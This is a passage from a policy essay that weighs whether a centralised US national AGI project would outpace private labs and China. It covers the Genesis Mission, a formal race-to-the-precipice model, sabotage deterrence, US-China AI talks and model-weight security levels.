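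Procurement is easier to fix, because many delays come from rules Congress can waive. Agencies can already use "other transactions", flexible agreements outside the usual purchasing rules, and the Energy Department has used them for its AI programme. But private companies can build very quickly. Berg and Ho point out that xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally count as impressive.

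A merger could also leave the country with fewer rival approaches to research. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but it was OpenAI that bet on making it much larger. If the two had shared a research director in 2018, a committee might have decided whether to make that bet. This is only an anecdote, but there is some measured evidence from another industry. The economists Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer studied the American government's break-up of the Bell telephone monopoly in 1984 and found that patenting then rose by nearly a fifth, thanks to companies outside the old monopoly. Patents are a rough measure of progress, though, and Bell's own laboratory had invented the transistor while the monopoly was at its strongest. A state project could keep several teams on different approaches, as Groves did with uranium. But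 its director would still decide when a team had failed, whereas a private laboratory that most investors have given up on can carry on as long as one will fund it.

Day-to-day management may matter more than any of these, and it is the hardest to predict. An AI laboratory's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to promote, which failed training run to investigate, when to tidy up old code and how teams share what they learn. An organisation that gets enough of them wrong could fall behind a rival with a fraction of its chips. When several companies compete, the best-run one tends to pull ahead and the others copy it or lose staff to it, but a single project lacks this pressure and may be run well or badly.

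The economists Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and their colleagues studied management in more than 10,000 organisations in twenty countries. They found that government-owned firms were usually poorly managed, and that stronger competition went with better management. Both findings count against a state monopoly. However, firms owned by families or founders also did badly, which doesn't mean that founders can't run an AI company. The surveys covered factories, shops, hospitals and schools, so they provide little evidence about research laboratories.

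There are measurements for clearances, some indirect evidence on competition and management, and mostly opinion on everything else. Hadshar and Davidson also name bureaucracy and lost innovation as drawbacks of centralising, but leave open whether these would outweigh the gain from pooled compute. A project would probably lose least if it kept the companies' staff, pay and managers and let several teams compete for chips. It would then be much like the present industry, except that a government official would decide who gets the compute.

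### The Genesis Mission

The nearest American case is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. The order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department runs it through its 17 national laboratories. It aims at scientific discovery, not AGI, and its official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade by applying AI to problems such as fusion power, new materials and the electricity grid.

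FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* reports that Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, has complained that people talk too much about the AI and forget that it is for science and engineering. The Department of Energy now says on its website that the mission will harness "Super Intelligence (SI)", where an older version of the same sentence, on its *Genesis Mission* page, had "AI". The change could easily mislead a reader, because the department has adopted the government's new word without changing the programme's aim.

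The Genesis Mission's main product is a platform that gives scientists access to supercomputers, data, AI models and automated laboratories. Private companies supply much of this. Users can choose among commercial frontier models through a shared gateway. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* lists new machines that include one built with AMD and two built with Nvidia and Oracle. To outpace these companies, a government would first have to stop depending on them or take them over.

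The Genesis Mission's budget is modest. "There's no doubt we're limited," Gil said. By the summer of 2026 the Energy Department had awarded $320 million to develop the platform and set aside just over $290 million for research teams, mostly from its ordinary funds. The White House asked Congress for another $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing, to support the mission and build more supercomputers. Both chambers turned the request down, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft offered at most about $468 million for Genesis work, and Congress had until 11 December to agree on a budget.

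Other commitments are larger. About 15 federal agencies have promised more than $5 billion between them. In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million from partners outside government, and by November FedScoop put industry's commitments at $2.5 billion. Industry's commitments are mostly compute, model access and other help in kind, which the companies can supply for less than the list price. The five big technology companies in the PYMNTS figures spend about $2.5 billion a day on property and equipment.

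The order required a demonstration of the platform by the middle of 2026. It took place at a summit in Washington on 22 July, after "several delays and false starts", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). The audience saw a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some and impressed others. Officials were especially proud that a user from any partner institution could now reach everything with a single login. An official at Oak Ridge National Laboratory said this had taken several months because it was an administrative problem as well as a technical one. Most large companies solved it for their own staff years ago, but they don't have to get 17 laboratories and dozens of outside partners to accept each other's logins.

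Genesis moved quickly for a government programme. The department opened the competition for research money in March, received thousands of applications, and announced 278 awards four months later to teams from 342 institutions. It was still slow by private standards, as eight months passed between the order and the awards, about twice as long as xAI needed to build its cluster. But the comparison proves little, because xAI was building its own cluster and answered to Elon Musk, while Genesis had to choose fairly among outside applicants and account for public money.

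The Institute for Progress, a think tank that studies innovation policy, supports the Genesis Mission but thinks it is trying to do too much. The Manhattan Project had one goal, while Genesis had 26, ranging from fusion to old nuclear records. The institute advises the Department of Energy to choose fewer goals, decide whether the platform or the research problems come first, and set targets that Congress can check. It recommends that Congress provide more money once the department has done this. By November the number of goals had instead grown to 33, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026).

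The institute also says the list is hard to cut because each national laboratory specialises in different problems, and senators and representatives may oppose a programme that leaves out the laboratory in their state. A company that drops a product annoys its customers and some of its staff, but its budget doesn't depend on their votes. A state AI project would face the same political pressure over where to put its data centres and jobs. A president could resist this pressure during a war, when money and secrecy are easy to get, but probably not through ten years of peace.

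The institute says private companies are often better supplied than federal researchers with chips, talent and money. Because they also spend far more, it suggests the government may do better to coordinate and take on early risks than to lead. It sees the government's advantages in unusual scientific data, large instruments, classified work and problems that need national coordination, but these are not what a frontier laboratory mainly lacks.

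Nobody has asked the Energy Department to build AGI or given it the money, so Genesis isn't evidence that a state AGI project would fail. The same is true of Apertus, the small Swiss public model, and more widely of the efforts of governments outside the United States and China. Leicht (2026) writes in *The Moonshot* that these middle powers have spent years failing to get close to the frontier, but also, in the subtitle, that real sovereign AI "has never been tried". Genesis does show that officials can compare a project to the Manhattan Project without giving it the same budget, single goal or freedom from Congress.

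### A lead over whom?

A state project could get far ahead of every American company just by the government stopping the companies from developing AI, even if the project moved no faster than they had.

In the earlier example, the leading American developer is two months ahead of its nearest domestic rival and eight months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory. Suppose the government turns the leader into a state project and bans its domestic rivals from frontier training. Its lead over them then grows by a month every month, but its lead over the Chinese laboratory is still eight months. If hiring, clearances and moving to a secure site stop its work for six months, that lead falls to two. Absorbing the chips of two equal competitors would gain the project about six months, on the estimate above, and return its lead over the Chinese laboratory to the eight months the company had.

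The US government has already shown that it can quickly hold a company back. In June 2026 it imposed export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. Leicht describes Fable 5 as the leading frontier model at the time. He says officials were worried about cybersecurity at home and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. For two and a half weeks, Anthropic's competitors were closer to the lead even though their models had not improved.

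A ban may be enough for people who mainly want to bring the companies under public control. It would be a bad choice for those who want to beat China, who need the project to improve faster than the companies would have, and that would be difficult to check. Officials could compare the project's models with the best foreign ones, but China's progress also depends on other things, including what Chinese developers learn from American models. The most useful comparison would be with American companies working under the same conditions, but the ban would have made that impossible.

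## Would a national project calm or intensify the race?

The estimates so far assume that China would continue at its current pace if the United States started a project. Chinese leaders would probably respond by speeding up their own work or trying to disrupt the American effort, though they might instead decide they were too far behind to compete.

People who expect the response to be dangerous usually point to race dynamics, the pressure on competitors to trade caution for speed because each fears that another will arrive first. If a developer spends three months on extra tests, it alone is set back by the delay, while everyone benefits from any disaster the tests prevent. If it skips the tests, its rivals have a reason to skip theirs, even if none of them is reckless.

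### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this reasoning into a game. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value from 0 to a maximum *μ* equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

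A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* is large when ability decides the race and small when a team can win by skimping on safety.

Suppose two teams have *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, and neither knows either team's capability. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.45. A team that cuts its safety to 0.8 raises its chance of winning to 59.5 percent and its expected value to 0.476, so it makes the cut, and its rival then has a reason to do the same. The cuts stop helping once both teams reach 0.5, where each has an expected value of 0.25. A team that moved alone to 0.4 would lower its expected value to 0.238, and one that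 moved alone to 0.6 would lower it to 0.243. Both teams choosing 0.5 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster there is 50 percent, and both teams are worse off than if they had both taken full precautions, which would have given each an expected value of 0.5.

For *n* teams in this state of ignorance, the equilibrium safety level is *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1. More teams and more enmity both lower it.

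Knowledge of the teams' capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so the weakest teams take the largest risks. With two teams, this level is *x*/2. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third and the chance of disaster is 67 percent. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*. The average gap between two teams is one-third, so the risk is again 67 percent.

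The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams nearly always increase the danger. The exception is when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability, because the winner among many teams is unlikely to be a weak one taking desperate risks. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge, which seems to support a national project. They also suggest reducing enmity between teams by building trust or agreeing on common aims.

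A national project might reduce the number of competitors but increase the enmity between them. Suppose it turned a race between five companies with an enmity of 0.5 into a race between two governments. If enmity stayed the same, the risk when capabilities are public would fall from 67 to 42 percent. If enmity doubled because soldiers and spies had taken over from companies, that risk would stay at 67 percent. In the other two columns, the merger would still help, but by at most ten percentage points.

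The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure *μ* or *e* for real governments. The game has only one race, each team chooses its level of safety once, and every team has the same enmity towards every other. Teams can't steal from or attack each other. Merging teams doesn't make them more capable in the game, although pooling compute is one of the main reasons for wanting a national project. Readers who discussed the paper on the forum LessWrong, under the heading *AI arms race*, proposed adding a government regulator. They also pointed out that some safety work makes an AI more effective, so precautions wouldn't always slow a team down.

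*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points to another assumption, that a disaster hurts every team equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the players race however large the shared catastrophe is. Waiting is normally worthwhile when a mistake would do serious harm, but it loses its value if the winner gets a large advantage and somebody else will take the same gamble anyway. Fear of AI alone may therefore not calm a race, because each side also needs some reason to think that the other will wait.

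### What a longer lead is worth

When capabilities are public and enmity *e* equals 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one that is 0.6 ahead chooses 0.6. Hadshar and Davidson make the same argument without the algebra in their note for Forethought. They argue that a bigger lead reduces the United States' need to race, so speeding up now could allow it to go slowly later. They most want extra time between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens human survival and safety research is most valuable. In the formula, though, halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead.

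Hadshar and Davidson see several ways centralising might fail to produce the lead, besides bureaucracy and lost innovation. China might centralise too, and might be better at it. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, or put more effort into stealing the model. Even with a longer lead, the people running a project meant to beat China might be unwilling to pause.

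A hypothetical example shows how much depends on China. Suppose the United States would need 24 months to build AGI and China 30, a lead of six months. If centralising made American work 20 percent faster, the United States would need 24 ÷ 1.2 = 20 months.

| China's speed-up in response | Months China needs | American lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 |
| 10 percent | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| 15 percent | 26.1 | 6.1 |
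| 20 percent | 25 | 5 |
| 25 percent | 24 | 4 |

The break-even point, at which a Chinese speed-up would bring the lead back to six months, is a little over 15 percent. This is well below the American speed-up of 20 percent because, if both countries sped up equally, the lead would shrink in the same proportion as their development times. Delays at home would lower the break-even point further. If moving staff and machines into the project delayed the Americans by three months, they would need 23 months, and a Chinese speed-up of only 3.4 percent would bring the lead back to six.

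A longer lead can still leave less time overall. The United States can stay first only by finishing before China, so China's finishing date limits how cautious it can be. If China speeds up by 10 percent, that date moves from month 30 to month 27.3. The Americans then have 1.3 more months to work with nearly finished AI, but the world has 2.7 fewer months in total. Someone who expects the best safety research to be done on the most advanced models might accept that trade-off, but laws, treaties and public debate also need the earlier months.

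History suggests that rivals can speed up by more than 15 percent. The public genome project had about seven years left when its private rival appeared in 1998, and it finished in five, a speed-up of roughly 40 percent. But the public scientists could buy faster machines, whereas Chinese developers can't freely buy the best chips. A closer political parallel is Japan's Fifth Generation programme, a civilian project that helped DARPA win money for a military one.

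Hadshar and Davidson think centralising would probably intensify the race with China. They say they could be wrong if China lacks the compute to respond, or if the American merger goes surprisingly well. Racing within the United States might also continue, since teams inside the project could still compete.

### A reason for sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would invite attack. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time and is now Meta's chief AI officer. None of the three opposes American strength in AI.

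In "The Manhattan Trap", Katzke and Futerman expect a rival to act before the winner of the race can dominate it. The rival could start with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run or damage the chips, and later attack power stations or the data centres themselves. It could see the project's buildings and power lines by satellite, and the project's staff might talk.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every state expects its rivals to wreck an attempt at dominance, none has much reason to try. They think the great powers are already roughly in this position. To make it more stable, they want states to tell rivals in advance which actions would lead to which attacks, and to put data centres far from cities. They also want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and have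 the United States make more of its own chips.

Within weeks, RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after a visible attack. Under the AI version, a state would have to strike first, in peacetime, because it believed another country's computer program was improving too fast. Bombing a data centre in Texas, for example, would start a war with a nuclear power.

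Jason Ross Arnold wrote in AI Frontiers that rivals can count a project's buildings but can't see better algorithms in photographs. A government that watched only the buildings could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran later installed many more. Copies of model weights would be easier to replace than centrifuges. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, have replied that deterrence is still the best option.

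These objections seem strong against the idea that deterrence would keep the peace. They offer much less reassurance to someone planning a national project, because an attack that fails to stop the project can still do a lot of harm. In the invented example, centralising saved the Americans four months, so sabotage that delayed them by four months would cancel the whole gain.

A centralised project would increase the risk of attack mainly because its purpose would be obvious. A rival can tell itself that a company's data centre is there to sell software, but it would struggle to believe that of a site run by the Pentagon to reach superintelligence first. Size matters less, because large private data centres would also be visible, and some will be as big as anything a government is likely to build soon. If size alone provoked attacks, American companies would already be in danger. A centralised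 project might also concentrate its chips in fewer places and leave no competing laboratory to carry on if an attack succeeded.

### What China is doing

China would have to change course before it could match a centralised American project. Its main policy documents emphasise wide use of AI more than rapid development of AGI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan for using AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan sets targets of more than 70 percent penetration for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, but no target date for AGI. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI and a strong focus on applications.

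The documents don't rule out a more ambitious aim. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to take seriously the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators render as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The first is a goal like OpenAI's, while the second means little more than a good chatbot. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology are among the researchers who think Americans underestimate Chinese interest in AGI by looking mainly at language models. In a 2025 study of Wuhan, they and their colleagues described work on AI that learns by acting in a physical and social environment, which they see as another route to AGI.

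Some Chinese companies are much more open about pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said that AGI is his company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. His company had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

China's AI effort looks scattered for a country with such a powerful central government. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and others compete for users and staff, and often publish their model weights. A 2025 RAND study by Kyle Chan and colleagues found state support at every level of the industry, from chips and electricity to research and applications, much of it through local governments and investment funds. One national AI fund set up that year had about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The five American companies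 that spend the most on property and equipment now together spend that much in a little over three days, though the fund is only one of many sources of Chinese public money.

Beijing could still direct its companies quickly. Chinese regulators review chatbots before companies offer them to the public, and in 2025 officials discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 processors, the best it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, a shortage of chips would limit China's response to an American project more than a lack of control over its companies would.

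However, China wouldn't need a very large merger to reach the break-even point of 26 months. At the growth rates used for the American industry, combining two equal developers brings progress forward by about four months, which would cut China's time in the invented example from 30 months to 26.

Chinese officials already describe American policy as an attempt to suppress Chinese AI. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports that on 1 December the commerce ministry accused Washington of restricting advanced chips and remote access to foreign computing power for this purpose. The ministry's spokesperson called China's own new economic laws "defensive in nature". Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says are already being used for cyberattacks. This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for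 its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Global Times is a Communist Party newspaper and the ministry was arguing a case, so the report doesn't prove what Chinese leaders privately believe. But they are unlikely to see a national superintelligence project as more defensive than a limit on chip sales.

### Talk of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks talk of a race is itself dangerous. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues there is little evidence that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, and that Americans could make the claim true by repeating it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that American racing would also lead China to race.

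He and Stephen Cave, also at Cambridge, had made a broader version of the argument in 2018. They separated the dangers of talking about a race from those of running one, or of somebody winning it. The talk alone can make caution look like weakness and cooperation look like helping an enemy. It also suits companies that want less regulation and agencies that want more money.

The American "missile gap" shows how this can happen. In the late 1950s politicians and journalists warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful, fewer than the United States. The Americans still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles over the next few years, and the Soviet Union built up its own force in response. The scientists who feared a German atomic bomb had similarly overestimated Germany's progress.

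Rhetoric can't explain the whole race, though. Chinese companies would want better models even if no American politician ever mentioned a race, because they compete with each other and with American products. And if Chinese leaders did start a secret project, calm language in Washington wouldn't stop it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is more useful as a warning that a government should have good evidence that its opponent is racing before it spends hundreds of billions of dollars to win.

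### The dialogue with Beijing

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, which is one way to get that evidence. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two sides agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

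The United States and China published the agreement under different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using its new term for AI in general, while China's State Council confirmed an "AI Dialogue". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't contain it. The difference could matter if the governments ever tried to limit superintelligence in the usual sense, because the American term would already refer to all AI.

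On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad.

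Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not start major military operations by itself. In the vaguer Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which cites the state news agency Xinhua. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting mentions the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

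So far the talks cover accidents, testing and military use. Neither country has promised to train smaller models or build them more slowly, and Bessent insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would come closer to the choice of safety in the model, but they would be much harder to agree on.

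A centralised project could help with this in one respect. If the US government directed all American frontier development, its negotiators could offer to stop a training run and know that the laboratory would obey. At present they would first need a law or the companies' consent. But the project's staff would also have more to hide, and would hesitate to show Chinese officials how they tested a model because the tests would reveal what it could do. In the two-team case in the table, making capabilities public cuts the risk from 56 to 42 percent when enmity is 0.5, but makes no difference when enmity is 1. The exchange of test methods that Bessent wants would therefore be more useful before a military project raised suspicions than after.

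The next round was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site UDN. By early December neither government appeared to have published an account of it. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and that the trade truce between their countries expires on 10 January. The AI talks are part of the same trade negotiations, so a dispute about tariffs or rare earths could stop them. If it did, Washington would have no regular channel for telling Beijing the purpose of a national project it began afterwards.

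## Could the lead be kept?

If a national project got ahead of China, it would have to stay ahead. The American lead in AI is so short that one theft could remove most of it, and some secrets leak without being stolen.

### How a lead leaks away

A state would lose its lead most completely if someone stole its model weights, because the thief would get a finished model without paying to train it. The thief would still need chips to run it, and whoever has more chips can run more copies or let each copy work on a problem for longer. A company that sells access to its model has to keep working copies in many data centres, while a secret project with no customers could keep fewer.

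Employees who leave an AI developer take knowledge of its methods with them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways a developer's methods could leak. A developer can lock up its model weights in one place, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories, so they are far harder to contain. An employee can pass some of them on in a brief conversation. A ban on private frontier work would stop researchers from taking what they know to an American competitor, but they could still take it abroad.

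Developers also give methods away by publishing them, as Google did with the transformer in 2017. A state project could stop publishing, though rivals who see that a product works sometimes figure out how to build it.

A follower can also use distillation, which means sending a better model many questions and training its own model to answer the same way. This saves much of the work of collecting good training material, though it doesn't copy the weights. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. Yusuf Mahmood, a witness before the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026, described an "illicit, state-backed campaign" to extract American AI technology. Companies can close suspicious accounts, but the only sure defence is to let no outsider use the model.

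Finally, a developer may publish the weights themselves, to win users or on principle. It can't take them back afterwards.

A secret project without customers could choose to end publication, distillation and open-weight releases. Doing so would keep its best models from the factories and hospitals that Chessen and Martell want to reach. Spies and departing staff could still leak its work.

### How far behind China is

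In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Mahmood told Congress that people generally consider China about seven months behind.

Epoch AI's figure compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. The figure also depends on benchmarks, which developers can train for, so an open model may look closer to the frontier than it is in ordinary use. The British figure is specific to China, but a model that is four months behind at hacking could be further behind at research. Success on a test also doesn't show how a model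 would do against a network that people are defending. Both figures leave out models that American companies have so far used only internally, and both would miss a secret Chinese project.

Lags like these usually measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now, but a government needs to know how long China would take to match today's best American model. If the lag were four months and Chinese developers were progressing half as fast as American ones, they would take eight months to match that model.

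### What Gladstone AI reported

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) make the most alarming case about security. Jeremie and Edouard Harris are brothers who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on the security implications of AI. Over a year they interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers and intelligence officers, staff at leading AI companies, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. They also toured a large data centre with former special forces operators. They ask what would have to be fixed for a national project to succeed, without arguing for or against one.

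Harris and Harris conclude that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two security flaws that together would have let someone copy the company's most valuable weights unnoticed. He said that managers knew about the flaws and left them unfixed for months. Other researchers believed that a single idea could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Harris and Harris point to DeepSeek, which published three fairly simple techniques that, by their account, gave it a gain of that size.

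Harris and Harris also worry about staff. A senior researcher told them that well over half the researchers at frontier laboratories were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. Former officials said that Beijing puts pressure on Chinese nationals through relatives in China, and sometimes does the same to American citizens of Chinese origin. Harris and Harris accept that Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American AI. Excluding them all would make a project safer from this kind of pressure, but might also leave it without much of a lead.

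Data centres are vulnerable to sabotage. One former special forces operator thought an attack costing about $20,000 could put a $2 billion site out of action, and the site's security chief estimated repairs would take at least six months. Many replacement parts come from China, which could delay them. One Taiwanese company makes about 70 percent of the small chips that monitor servers, so a flaw in its products could affect data centres everywhere.

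Harris and Harris recommend new data centres in remote places, with security designed in from the start because much of it can't be added later. They want the National Security Agency to help all the frontier laboratories, staff to be vetted faster, and the most sensitive parts to be made in American factories. They also want the government to disrupt Chinese AI work. They think the Energy Department would probably have to oversee any national project, while private investors kept paying for research and received part of the profits. Most of the specialists they asked, including some government officials, didn't think the government would be good at running the project from day to day.

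Outsiders can check very little of this. Nearly all the witnesses are anonymous, and the public version blacks out the details of the attacks and many of the proposed remedies. That is reasonable, since the details could help an attacker, but it means readers can't tell whether a claim comes from ten people or one. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, in TIME, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the claims about the company "appear outdated". Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the magazine that criminal gangs had stolen secrets from Nvidia and that Chinese intelligence was far more capable. His comments support the general picture, but not the particular stories. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) calls the laboratories "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", but it relies on the Gladstone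 report, so it isn't independent support.

Harris and Harris's claim that China announced a $275 billion investment in AI infrastructure is misleading. They think the investment could be the first decisive move towards a national superintelligence strategy, but they link to a statement by the Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, which had promised the AI industry a trillion yuan of finance over five years. That was about $137 billion at market exchange rates, and Harris and Harris doubled it to allow for lower Chinese prices.

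They also go too far when they say that the United States has no lead to lose until it secures its laboratories. If China could steal everything, its models should be about as good as American ones, but the Chinese models available more than a year later were still months behind. China might lack the chips to use what it steals, or be hiding its best work. Still, the gap suggests that theft, however serious, has not eliminated the American lead.

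### Five levels of security

The usual measure of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It defines five security levels by which attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and disloyal employees |
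| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading intelligence services |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable intelligence services |

A national superintelligence project would need security level 5 (SL5), because it would be attackers' top priority. At that level a developer keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, inspects its devices regularly and formally verifies its most important hardware. The security levels only cover theft, so even SL5 wouldn't prevent someone from destroying the data centre.

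Companies rarely say which level they have reached. In May 2025 Anthropic said the new protections for its Claude Opus 4 model should stop criminals and most other attackers, but were not designed to stop the most sophisticated states. This is closest to SL3. Anthropic has since rewritten its safety policy, so the statement is a poor guide to its current security. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends particular RAND levels for models with certain dangerous abilities, but does not claim that the company has reached them.

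One security expert told Harris and Harris that even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a massive investment, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new buildings. A cyber operative they interviewed described existing clusters of AI chips as "not even close to being close". Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Developers have only recently had detailed requirements to work from. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026, and it aims for protection that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable attackers but does not guarantee it.

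### One target or several

In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson compare the security of a single project with that of several. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money than any one company and better access to government protection. But it would be a more attractive target, so spies would try harder and might start earlier, before its defences were ready.

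Merging three companies might replace three security systems with one, which would remove some weak points. But each employee and building would still give a spy another opportunity, and a project much larger than the companies it replaced could be more exposed. The government could also protect several companies without merging them, or set strict security standards and have the companies pay to meet them.

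Hadshar and Davidson expect that model weights would be harder to steal from a single project but that rivals would want them more, and they can't say which effect would be larger. They think centralising is more likely to keep weights away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which is a problem for people who want the project mainly to beat China.

An invented example shows how much theft could shorten a lead. Suppose a project is seven months ahead, has a 30 percent chance of having its weights stolen, and would be one month ahead after a theft. Its expected lead is 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.2 months. Perfect security would raise this to seven, a gain of 1.8 months. If moving to a secure site stopped work for longer than that, the move would reduce the expected lead.

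Suppose instead that there are two companies, the second two months behind the first, and that each has an independent 30 percent chance of being stolen from.

| What the rival steals | Chance | Lead left, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 7 |
| Only the second company's weights | 21% | 3 |
| The leader's weights | 30% | 1 |

The expected lead is now 4.4 months. A single project would have a longer expected lead if its own chance of theft stayed below about 44 percent. However, the thefts are unlikely to be independent, because the companies use similar software and hire from the same small group of researchers. If one weakness always exposed both companies at once, their expected lead would be 5.2 months again, and a single project would need a chance of theft below 30 percent to do better. The argument that a single project is safer because it has fewer sites to guard is therefore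 weaker if the companies share the same weaknesses.

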